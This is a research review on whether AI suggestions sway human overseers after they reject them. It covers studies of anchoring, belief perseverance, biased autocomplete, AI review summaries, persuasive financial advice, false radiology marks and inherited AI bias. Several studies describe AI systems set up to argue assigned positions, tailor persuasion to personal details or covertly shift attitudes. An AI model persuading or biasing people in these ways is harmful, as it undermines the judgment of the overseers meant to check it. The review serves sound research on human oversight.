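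Most evidence for this account was indirect until *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) measured people's situation models directly. In the study, 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died in a river. One source in the report accused a pharmaceutical company of dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence for this. After each statement, participants answered nine questions about the situation, such as how dangerous the water would be to drink, and their answers showed how far they relied on the dumping story. After a 45-minute delay, they rated their agreement with claims such as that the company should take responsibility.

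Each source was either a reputable journalist or an unreliable blogger. Half of the participants learned which before reading the source's statement, and the other half only after answering the nine questions about it. If people base their later judgments on their situation models, a source's credibility should affect those judgments only when people learn it early enough to build it into the model.

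The results fitted this prediction. People who knew about the sources in advance agreed more strongly with the accusation at the end when the accuser was credible, and less strongly when the retractor was credible. Late information about the sources had no detectable effect, even though it came well before the final test. This counts against the idea that continued influence comes only from failing to recall the retraction when making a judgment, because late information should then have helped too.

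Hey and colleagues then tested whether the situation models mediated these effects, meaning that credibility changed the models and the models predicted the final judgments. The models fully mediated the effect of the accuser's credibility. The total effect was 0.35 standard deviations, and the part that bypassed the models was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The models only partly mediated the effect of the retractor's credibility, where 0.24 of the total effect of 0.32 bypassed them.

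Surprisingly, in the early-information groups, people's first model, measured before the retraction, predicted their final judgments about as well as their revised model did, even with the revised model held constant. Hey and colleagues suggest that the retraction led people to form a new model without overwriting the old one. A reviewer might likewise keep two accounts of the double charges in memory and draw on both.

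This is the most direct evidence for the model-updating account, but the experimenters varied the sources' credibility, not the situation models, so the link from model to judgment is a correlation. Some correlation was inevitable because both sets of questions were about the same event. Every participant read the accusation, so the experiment can't measure residual influence.

On this account, a replacement explanation should protect the reviewer. If a colleague points out the problem with the "Pay" button, the reviewer no longer needs retries to explain the double charges. Hey and colleagues review earlier studies in which alternative explanations weakened continued influence but often didn't remove it. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes people who keep only the original explanation from those who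 endorse both it and the alternative, and treats endorsing both as partial updating. A reviewer who blames both the button and the retries would have partially updated.

It should also matter when people learn how credible a source is. Participants who didn't yet know how credible the accuser was believed the accusation about as much as those who knew it came from a reputable journalist. If this carries over to AI tools, reviewers should learn a tool's error rate before they read its claims.

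### Explanations that outlive their evidence

People can also hold on to a belief because they have thought of their own reasons for it. This is one explanation for *belief perseverance*, in which a belief survives after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated the effect in two experiments with 204 female school and university students. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters gave them false reports of success or failure. The experimenters then revealed that they had chosen the results at random in advance. Participants still judged their own ability partly by the false result, and people who had watched both the task and the explanation still judged the participants' ability partly by it too.

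In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested whether explaining the evidence for a belief makes the belief last. Students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Some read that the successful one preferred risky choices, and others read that he preferred cautious ones. Some students then explained the pattern in writing. The experimenters told the students that both cases were fictitious, and asked what they personally believed about firefighters in general.

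For one measure, students estimated what percentage of good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new questions. Those who had seen opposite patterns still disagreed after learning that the cases were fictitious. The difference between them was 36 percentage points if they had written no explanation and 68 if they had. It was 81 among students who wrote no explanation and never learned that the cases were fictitious.

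These students understood that the cases were worthless but thought this had little to do with whether their belief was true. One who had read about a successful risk-taker warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". In the first of two experiments, Anderson and colleagues found that beliefs lasted better when students had written down a general principle, such as that firefighters must take risks to save lives, than when they had only restated the two cases. The second experiment did not reliably confirm this.

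Before opening `retry_payment`, the reviewer might have worked out why the AI's claim about a missing check made sense: banks are slow, programs resend requests, and the receiving system can't always tell a repeat from a new order. These reasons hold even if the AI was wrong about that check. After rejecting the claim, the reviewer may keep suspecting all the retry code in the program and think the suspicion is their own.

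The suspicion might be justified. Anderson and colleagues accept that even worthless evidence can make people think of a real mechanism or recall sound evidence. But the two groups of students couldn't both have been right about firefighters, and each got its view from the booklet it happened to receive. Similarly, if the AI had blamed the database, the reviewer might now be equally suspicious of databases.

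On this account, an AI's claim could be harder to discard if reviewers are asked to write out why it might be true before they check it. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking people to explain the opposite possibility, though they did not test this. The reviewer could, for example, spend a minute explaining how a program can retry payments safely.

### Looking in the wrong place

The claim can also do harm without distorting any of the reviewer's beliefs. Suppose the reviewer has 30 minutes to check ten functions and would normally spend 3 minutes on each. Checking the AI's claim about one function takes 12 minutes, which leaves 2 minutes for each of the other nine. The reviewer might judge every line they check correctly and still miss the fault because they have less time to look for it.

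A simple model shows how much this could matter. Say the chance of finding a fault after *t* minutes in the right function is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/3}$$

Cutting the reviewer's time from 3 minutes per function to 2 lowers the chance of finding the fault with the "Pay" button from 63 per cent to 49 per cent. These figures come from an illustrative curve, but the chance will fall whenever the lost time would have been useful.

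Measures such as the weight of advice can't detect this redirected attention. The reviewer could rate `retry_payment` at exactly 15 per cent and still produce a worse review than they would have without the tool. Whether the influence counts as contamination depends on how good the tool usually is. If its claims are often right, 12 minutes may have been a reasonable amount of time to spend on the function, even though it didn't help in this case. The time is harder to justify if the reviewer stays on the function after finding the check, or runs out of time without telling anyone which functions got only a quick look.

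To test this, researchers could give reviewers programs with known faults, show some of them a wrong claim about where a fault is, and record what they read and for how long. Half of the misled reviewers could then get extra time equal to what they had spent on the claim. If lost time is the only problem, those reviewers should find as many faults as people who never saw the claim. If they still find fewer, the claim has probably also affected where they look or how they interpret what they read.

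### What it takes to correct for an influence

A reviewer who suspects that the AI's claim has affected them could try to compensate. In 1994 Wilson and Brekke argued that this works only if people are aware of the unwanted influence, are motivated to correct it, know its direction and size, and can adjust their response.

Rejecting a suggestion can make the first two conditions harder to meet. Having found the AI's mistake, the reviewer may feel they have already dealt with the suggestion's influence. They also have little motive to correct their suspicion of retry code, because they regard it as their own opinion.

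The 90 probably pulled the risk rating upwards. The direction of the effect on the search is harder to guess, because a reviewer annoyed by a false alarm might read the other retry code too quickly. The size of these effects is harder still to estimate, since the reviewer never recorded an unaided rating. Even a reviewer who knew all this could not make up for unread code by changing the rating.

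Guessing the size wrongly can leave some of the influence in place or reverse it:

$$\text{residual influence} = \text{pull} - \text{correction}$$

If the AI's suggested rating of 90 has raised the reviewer's rating of the function from 15 to 30, the reviewer needs to subtract 15 points to correct for it. Subtracting only 10 would leave the rating too high at 20, and subtracting 25 would make it too low at 5. If the AI hadn't influenced the reviewer at all, correcting for its influence would make the rating worse.

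Wilson and Brekke's survey of earlier research, quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, found that making people aware of a possible influence sometimes removed it, but in other studies people corrected too little, corrected too much, or didn't change. *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* reports a likely case of over-correction. Eighty-three students did a task that brought certain character traits to mind, and then, in a supposedly unrelated task, judged a person whose behaviour had both good and bad sides. They judged the person in line with those traits unless the experimenters had reminded them of the first task, in which case their judgments shifted the other way.

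Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people can look for reasons why a figure is wrong without knowing how much it has influenced them. But they also warn that this can make an accurate judgment less accurate.

### Where the predictions differ

| Mechanism | What should protect the reviewer | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Writing down a rating before seeing the AI's | Learning about the "Pay" button |
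| Selective accessibility | Judging first, or listing reasons why `retry_payment` is sound | Finding only the flaw in the AI's argument |
| Incomplete updating | Another explanation for the double charges | Being told only that the AI was wrong |
| Belief perseverance | Explaining how retries could be safe | Proof that the AI's claim was false |
| Redirected attention | Reading all the code first, or getting the lost time back | Adjusting the final rating |

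Having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion should help against several of these mechanisms, so finding that it helps would not show which one was responsible. It should help least with incomplete updating, because a reviewer who reads all the code first but can't find the fault still has no explanation for the double charges when the AI offers one.

Telling reviewers that the "Pay" button caused the double charges would be more informative. If they then stop blaming retries but still rate `retry_payment` too high, they had blamed retries because they had no other cause to fill the gap in their story, and something else, such as the AI's number or the evidence it brought to mind, explains the rating. If they still distrust retry code in other programs, belief perseverance becomes the more likely explanation, because they have kept their general theory despite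 knowing the real cause.

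## Do AI suggestions sway people who do not accept them?

Any of these mechanisms could let a rejected AI suggestion keep influencing an overseer, but only an experiment can show whether it does. In a direct test, researchers would show some overseers a wrong suggestion, have them record that it is wrong, and then ask for their own judgment on a scale fine enough to reveal a small shift. Other overseers, chosen at random, would judge the same case without seeing the suggestion.

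None of the AI experiments described below does all of this, and it is unclear whether any other experiment does. Researchers have instead studied people who do not use an AI's text, people who have a low opinion of its advice, and people who disagree with it but become less confident.

### Leaving a suggestion unused

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* in *Science Advances*, reporting two experiments on autocomplete. In all, 2,582 people wrote about contested topics, some with an AI writing assistant that the experimenters had set up to favour one side.

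*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggested phrases of about 24 words, all favouring standardised tests, and could insert them by pressing tab. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinions on standardised testing and on unrelated topics, which disguised the study's purpose. People with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list.

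About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant inserted none of its words. Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among them, but other accounts are less definite. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also describe a shift in a group that includes these people. The group's average could have shifted even if their attitudes had not. If the 70 per cent who inserted text had shifted by 0.65 points and the rest not at all, the average shift would still have been 0.46 points, or nearly half a point. Only a separate estimate for the non-users would show whether their attitudes shifted, and the study's abstract doesn't mention one.

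Even a separate estimate would be hard to interpret, because participants chose whether to use the assistant. Suppose people with firm views prefer to write their own sentences, and most of them favour standardised tests. If they would have averaged 3.4 without the assistant, and the whole population 3.0, they would seem to have moved 0.4 points even if the suggestions had no effect on them. If opponents of testing ignored the assistant instead, the same comparison would hide a real effect. The second experiment allows a better comparison, because its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier. Researchers could compare each non-user's change of opinion with the change in the control group, whose opinions did not shift.

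People can also leave text unused without disagreeing with it. They may type quickly or prefer their own phrasing, and some may accept the AI's argument but put it in their own words. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The figure may be lower among those who inserted nothing, but many of them probably did not think the suggestions were wrong.

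Williams-Ceci offers three explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from what they have written, or the suggestions may make one side's arguments easier to think of. Only the last, which resembles the selective accessibility model of anchoring, could explain a shift in people who kept the AI's ideas out of their essays. The fixed list had a weaker effect, which suggests that part of the assistant's influence comes from writing with it, so people who keep its ideas out of their text should be influenced less.

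In the second experiment, participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The experimenters also warned some of them, chosen at random, that the assistant was biased. Some got the warning before writing and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their attitudes. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman told Scientific American, adding that nothing had helped.

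Participants who were warned that the assistant was biased had a reason to discount its suggestions, so they were closer to rejecting the source than people who merely left text unused. But a biased assistant can still make good arguments. A participant could believe the warning and still be convinced by the suggestion that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. So although the warnings failed to protect participants from one-sided advice, the participants had not necessarily rejected any of it.

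### Thinking little of the advice

Shoppers often say they trust other customers more than an AI. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether that trust keeps the AI from influencing them, using the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon displays on product pages. Their 278 participants considered buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product three times: after reading the seller's description, after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading the other. Wang and colleagues wrote a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing its judgments, so that, for example, the camera's autofocus was fast in one and slow in the other.

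On average, a summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points in its own direction on a five-point scale. In Wang and colleagues' model, the estimated shift was about 0.89 points when the summary came before the customer reviews and 0.39 when it came after them. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when they came first. In that position, negative summaries shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points and positive ones by about 0.3. Participants who saw the summary first had read only the seller's description, which may have left them little room to become more positive. Customer reviews had about the same influence in either position, so an early AI summary did not stop people from responding to them.

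When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews. "I listen to people over AI," one wrote. Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, and usually put the reviews first. But in about 28 per cent of cases they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had swayed them more. They ranked the summary above reviews that had swayed them more in only about 5 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people "were influenced by information they said they discounted".

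This analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't quite support that conclusion. Ranking a summary below the reviews is not the same as rejecting it, since someone could find both helpful. Another problem is that Wang and colleagues measured influence by the change in a person's rating immediately after each source appeared. Suppose someone rates a camera 4, drops to 2 after a negative summary, and stays at 2 after reading negative reviews. This measure counts the whole change as the summary's influence. But the reviews alone might also have brought the rating down to 2, in which case the participant could reasonably call them more helpful.

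The final ratings would provide a better test, because people who read a negative summary and then positive reviews ended up with the same information as people who read them in the opposite order. If those who read the summary first gave lower final ratings, the summary must have had an influence that the reviews did not fully undo. This test would still only compare early exposure with late exposure, since every participant saw a summary.

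A study of financial advice is similarly hard to interpret. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. The experimenters assigned the AI's ranking in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order. After the conversation, 47 per cent changed their ranking.

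People who had started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it (a correlation of 0.40) and also rated it as less correct (−0.23). It is tempting to conclude that the people who doubted the advice most were the ones who followed it most. But each of these correlations involves the starting distance, and together they say little about how doubt and movement relate to each other. The correlation between perceived correctness and movement could lie anywhere in the range

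$$(-0.23 \times 0.40) \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.23^2)(1 - 0.40^2)}$$

which runs from −0.98 to 0.80. The people who moved most could even be the ones who found the AI most convincing. And people who began further away did not appear to use a larger share of the room they had to move.

Few participants seem to have rejected the advice. Participants rated its correctness 5.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlation implies an average of about 5.1 even among people who started as far from the AI's ranking as possible.

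The randomised part of the experiment is more informative. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their own lives, such as their job or household income, while using the same evidence and still arguing for its assigned ranking. This tailoring raised the share who changed their ranking from 35 to 59 per cent, but participants' average rating of the AI's correctness hardly differed (5.38 without tailoring and 5.42 with it). A reviewer's opinion of a suggestion may therefore be a poor guide to how much it has swayed them. However, every participant talked to the AI, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their ranking without it.

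Advice without reasons can be as influential as advice with them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed the answers of 1,269 people who were asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, everyone read advice for or against pushing, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor".

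| Advice from ChatGPT | Approved of pushing after advice in favour | Approved of pushing after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| Without an argument | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument made no statistically detectable difference. Among people who followed the advice, those who believed it came from ChatGPT rated its source lower on moral authority than those who believed it came from the moral advisor (2.79 against 3.19 on a 0–6 scale, when the advice included an argument). But the advice swayed people about as much whichever source they believed it came from.

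If an AI's reasons aren't what sways people, finding a flaw in those reasons may not protect them. This is speculative, because these participants were free to follow the advice and many did. Nobody answered without advice, so the experiment can't show how far either recommendation shifted people. Participants also answered yes or no, so it can't show whether those who refused the advice had become less sure.

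*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) used a finer scale, asking 300 Americans to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated AI fact-checker, which was wrong about half the claims, and could revise their ratings. Some saw plausible reasons for the verdict, some saw no reasons, and others saw deliberately bad ones, such as a remark about cats in support of a verdict about humans. Even when the fact-checker gave no reasons, more than half of people moved towards its verdict. Getting a verdict often mattered more than the kind of reasons that came with it.

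Someone can easily reject an argument about cats but still think that the fact-checker reached the right verdict for reasons it didn't give. Similarly, an overseer who finds an AI's critique badly argued may still think its conclusion is right until they have checked it themselves.

These studies also provide little evidence about an AI that people believe to be unreliable. Krügel and colleagues introduced ChatGPT neutrally, as a chatbot that uses deep learning to talk like a human, and Sergeeva and colleagues told participants they were testing an assistant for checking health misinformation. The autocomplete warnings come closer, but they described the AI as biased, which is a milder criticism than calling it worthless. The best evidence about an adviser that people have reason to think worthless is still the older research on useless advice, including Schultze's experiments with supposedly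 random numbers from a computer.

### Disagreeing, but with less certainty

In medical imaging, the same expert can read the same scan with and without an AI, a comparison that most of these experiments lack. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened artery walls. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI system and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false AI mark.

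The radiologists rated each stretch of artery 1 (certainly no aneurysm), 2 (probably none), 3 (probably one) or 4 (certainly one). The table shows how they rated the places the AI had wrongly marked, and how often they recommended a follow-up MRI scan for those places. Each row covers three radiologists and 30 ratings.

| Radiologists | Rated 1 without AI | Rated 1 with the false mark | MRI recommended without AI | MRI recommended with the false mark |
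|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (under a year of neuroradiology) | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced group's ratings changed by a statistically detectable amount. A radiologist who gives a 2 but would have given a 1 without the AI still disagrees with it, but is less certain because of it. This is close to being swayed by a suggestion after judging it wrong, although nobody asked the radiologists to accept or reject each mark.

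The inexperienced group gave 12 fewer ratings of 1 when they saw the false marks. Some of the 12 must have become 2s and others 3s or 4s. The group's specificity, the share of scans without an aneurysm that readers correctly cleared, gives a rough idea of the split because Kim and colleagues counted only a 3 or 4 as reporting an aneurysm. Specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, or about five more false alarms in roughly 30 readings. So perhaps half of the 12 changes, or a little more, were only to a 2 ("probably none"). This estimate is uncertain because specificity counts false alarms anywhere in the scan, and the AI's marks could have made readers less likely to raise false alarms elsewhere. The fall in specificity was also too small to be statistically reliable with so few readings.

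A small loss of certainty can still affect a patient. The inexperienced radiologists recommended 12 more MRI scans with the false marks than without them. They may have recommended some of these scans without suspecting an aneurysm. Two radiologists in the study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An auditor might report an AI's warning that they think is mistaken, because ignoring it would look bad if it turned out to be right. Researchers who recorded only the auditor's decision could mistake this caution for a change in belief.

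The inexperienced radiologists may have been right to become less certain. Without the AI they found 69 per cent of the aneurysms, and with it they found all of them. Before the study, Kim and colleagues had also shown every participant five correct AI marks to build trust in the system. A mark from a system with that record is evidence, and may justify moving from "certainly none" to "probably none". The experiment shows that the AI influenced the radiologists more clearly than it shows that the AI contaminated their judgement, which is also Collins's objection to earlier studies of anchoring by AI.

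The very experienced group gave the same number of 1s with the false marks as without them. This is encouraging, but the group was three neuroradiologists, and 30 ratings are too few to rule out a small effect. Some ratings could also have risen while others fell, leaving the total unchanged. The investment study offers weak evidence that experience helps. Its less experienced investors moved further towards the AI (1.40 against 0.96 on a measure with a maximum of 4), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Longer-serving judges were not reliably better at disregarding inadmissible evidence. Expertise may help most when experts can settle the question by looking, as a neuroradiologist often can with an artery.

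Time pressure may make experts more open to an AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimates about as much weight as their own, averaging 0.51 on the measure that always stays between 0 and 1. The AI's influence grew when the pathologists were short of time. Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure made almost no difference to the effect of ordinary anchors. The findings may differ because a busy expert can sensibly save time by relying on a capable AI, but gains nothing by relying on an arbitrary number. The pathologists' average combines people who agreed with the AI and people who resisted it, so it can't show whether time pressure also increases the influence of an estimate they have rejected.

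### Parts of the missing experiment

There is fairly good evidence that AI can sway people who don't think especially well of it. There is much less evidence about people who have judged a suggestion wrong. The radiologists' 2s probably come closest, and several other studies contain parts of a direct test.

Some studies record explicit rejections. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 130 students decided whether to accept or reject each of eight AI suggestions for their writing, and half of them had to justify every decision in writing. The experiment measured which suggestions the students adopted. A follow-up could test whether the rejected suggestions still influenced them by asking them to assess the same passages later and comparing their assessments with those of students who had never seen the suggestions. The written reasons would help to distinguish students who thought a suggestion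 was wrong from those who preferred their own wording.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their answer about two-thirds of the time. Keeping it is close to judging the AI's answer wrong, but a choice between "sad" and "happy" can't show whether people moved partway toward the AI's view. That study and the research that *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) examines also test people on later cases without the AI. Those tests don't measure whether a rejected suggestion affects the case at hand.

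In an experiment with 853 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared participants who had no AI advice with participants who could not avoid it. When correct answers earned no money, the rate of "I don't know" answers was 35 per cent without advice and 1 per cent with it. Paying for accuracy made people more likely to override the AI, but the rate of "I don't know" answers among those with advice rose to only 7 per cent.

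So people can resist an AI's answer more often and still be far less willing than usual to withhold judgment. A rater who rejects an AI grader's 9 and enters a 6 might have said they couldn't tell if they hadn't seen the 9, and scores alone can't reveal that change. But these results are averages over whole groups, so they don't show whether the people who overrode the AI were the ones who would otherwise have said "I don't know".

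*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a working review process that includes both explicit decisions on AI suggestions and reviews made without the AI. Five reviewers accepted or declined the findings of automated judges on 120 AI-generated video advertisements. Two reviewers then assessed 60 of the advertisements with the findings hidden, though one of them had also taken part in the first round. The first-round reviewers accepted 75 per cent of the findings about how an advertisement showed its product, but only 46 per cent of the judge's findings matched the labels that reviewers gave without seeing them. These figures concern the acceptance of suggestions. To study rejected suggestions, researchers could use similar records to check whether reviewers who declined a finding still marked other aspects of the scene differently from someone who had never seen it.

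Such a comparison would have the same self-selection problem as the unused autocomplete. Suppose strict raters are more likely to reject the grader's 9, and those who reject it enter 5.2 on average but would have averaged 4.8 without seeing it. The 9 raised their scores by 0.4 points. If raters who never saw the 9 average 5.5, the comparison would miss this effect, because the raters who rejected the 9 still gave lower scores.

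One way round this is to use suggestions that nearly everyone rejects, and to compare everyone who saw the suggestion with everyone who did not. Say that 95 out of 100 raters reject the 9, and the other five enter 9 where they would have entered 5. Those five raise the group's average by

$$\frac{5 \times (9 - 5)}{100} = 0.2 \text{ points}$$

If nearly everyone rejects the 9, but the group that saw it still gives ratings a full point higher than the other group, most of the difference must come from people who rejected it. However, a suggestion bad enough for nearly everyone to reject may also be unusually easy to disregard. For more plausible errors, baseline ratings could be collected weeks in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did. Researchers could then compare the change in each rejecter's judgment with the change among similar people who never saw the suggestion.

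## Does the influence carry over to later cases?

A rater who rejects an automated grader's score of 9 usually has other answers left to mark. If the grader is always too generous to long answers, its scores might gradually make the rater too generous to them as well, even when the grader hasn't suggested a score.

Researchers have studied carryover mainly with simple visual tasks, where they can control the AI's errors. People do repeat those errors on new cases, but it is much less clear whether they repeat errors from suggestions they rejected.

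### Repeating the AI's errors alone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) started this line of work with a simulated medical test. Participants looked at images of 2,500 dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. A majority of dark cells indicated the disease for some participants, and a majority of light cells indicated it for the others. A supposed AI labelled each image "positive" or "negative", with the label shown above the image. The labels were always wrong on images with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones, and correct on all the others.

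In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 images, including ten that the AI got wrong. Students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. This shows only that people followed some bad advice while they were receiving it. The other two experiments, with almost 200 people each, added a phase in which the AI was switched off. The table gives the share of the misleading images (the 40/60 ones) that each group got wrong.

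| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | No AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people made about half as many of these errors once the AI was gone, but still over three times as many as people who had never used it. In the third experiment, the error rate of people who had used the AI hardly fell once it was gone.

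The AI's error also spread to a kind of image it had never labelled. The unaided phases included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI gave 74 per cent of these images the label that it had wrongly given to the 40/60 ones, compared with 53 per cent among people who had not yet used it.

Doing the task unaided first did not protect people, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. The group that started alone got 7 per cent of the misleading images wrong, then 37 per cent once it had the AI's labels, the same as people who had the AI from the start. These participants had practised on earlier images but still saw each new image together with the AI's label, so the experiment did not test whether it helps to judge each image before seeing its label.

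The basic result has held up. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used the same task to test warnings. People who had used the AI without being warned later misclassified 24 per cent of the misleading images on their own, compared with 6 per cent among people who had read the warning but never had the AI's help. About four-fifths of the unwarned AI users said they had noticed errors in its advice. On average they estimated its error rate at 19 per cent, close to the true figure of 17.

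So people can know that an AI makes mistakes, and roughly how often, and still repeat its mistakes. But people can notice some errors without rejecting every one. In the third experiment of 2023, people with the AI overruled it on 63 per cent of the misleading images and accepted its labels on the rest. Their later errors could come entirely from the labels they had accepted.

The spread of the scores suggests that a minority of people made most of the later errors. If everyone in that experiment had had the same one-in-three chance of misclassifying each of the ten misleading images, individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15. The actual figure was 0.38, closer to the 0.47 that would have resulted if a third of people had got all ten wrong and the rest had got them all right. Perhaps the people who repeated the AI's errors had believed its labels, while those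 who had rejected the labels were unaffected. Comparing each person's errors in the two phases could confirm this, but the group averages can't.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, dermatology professor Joseph Kvedar called the design "almost flawless" as psychology, but pointed out that the study involved neither trained clinicians nor approved diagnostic software.

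### Drifting towards an AI while usually overruling it

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (December 2024), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot recorded what people did with each piece of advice, which maktheir work more relevant to rejection. In their experiment with sad and happy faces, people could change their answer after seeing an AI's. Exactly half of the groups of faces were sadder than average, but the AI called about 65 per cent of all the groups sad. It had learned from people who called 53 per cent of them sad, and had exaggerated their slight bias.

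People kept their answer in about two-thirds of disagreements with the AI, but over the 300 trials their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, shifted towards "sad". Before working with the AI, they called 49.9 per cent of the groups of faces sad. With the AI, their first answers were "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks.

Other participants saw answers from human partners, and the experimenters misled some people about whose answers they were seeing. Each of the four groups had 50 people.

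| Source of the answers | What people believed | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (not statistically reliable) |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to rejected advice. People who thought human answers came from an AI gave in almost twice as often as people who thought the AI's answers came from a human, but their own judgments did not drift further. How often people give in therefore can't fully explain how much their judgments drift.

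This doesn't show that the answers they rejected caused the drift. The human partners called only about 55 per cent of the groups sad, so people who gave in to them would often have switched to "happy", whereas people who gave in to the AI would more often have switched to "sad". Fewer accepted answers could therefore have had a larger effect if most of them were "sad". The drift might also have come from trials where people and the AI agreed, because an AI that leans towards "sad" confirms people's "sad" answers more often than their "happy" ones.

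Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational for people to learn from an AI system they think is better than they are. This one was right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the people it had learned from. Participants had reason to give its answers some weight, but not to adopt its bias towards "sad", and they had no way to separate the two.

In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer before they saw it, so they couldn't copy the answer or adjust to it on that trial. One algorithm's estimates were 25 points too high on average. After 50 people had worked with it over five blocks, their own estimates averaged about 5 points too high. In a larger group that spent only 30 trials with each of three algorithms, the biased one raised estimates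 by about 2 points. Another, which made equally large errors in both directions, caused no detectable drift.

Participants thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had equal influence by Glickman and Sharot's measures. They rated the biased algorithm's influence about the same as that of the algorithm whose errors went both ways.

In both of these experiments the AI was still giving answers between trials. Glickman and Sharot also tested people after they had stopped seeing the AI's output. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. Afterwards participants chose the White man 38 per cent of the time, up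 from 32 per cent. Among people who had viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28 to 27 per cent. Nobody had asked the participants whether the pictures were realistic, so it seems possible for people to be influenced somewhat without deciding to accept a suggestion. But these participants had no occasion to reject the pictures either.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a similar drift in medical estimates. People who worked with a biased AI gave higher and higher estimates for dengue fever, even before they saw its advice on each case. With an unbiased AI, estimates fell.

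### Right answers with wrong reasons

An overseer can also accept an AI's verdict and learn something false from the reasons it gives. For example, an AI grader might correctly mark an answer down but blame the wrong sentence, and the overseer might then look for the same supposed fault in the next answer.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 160 people to tell apart Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings. Participants classified 12 photographs with one of four kinds of help, classified six more without help, and then described each style in their own words. The AI's classifications were always correct, but one group received explanations that described features of the wrong style. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

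| Help on the first 12 photographs | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| AI's answer only | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86% | 63% | 55% |

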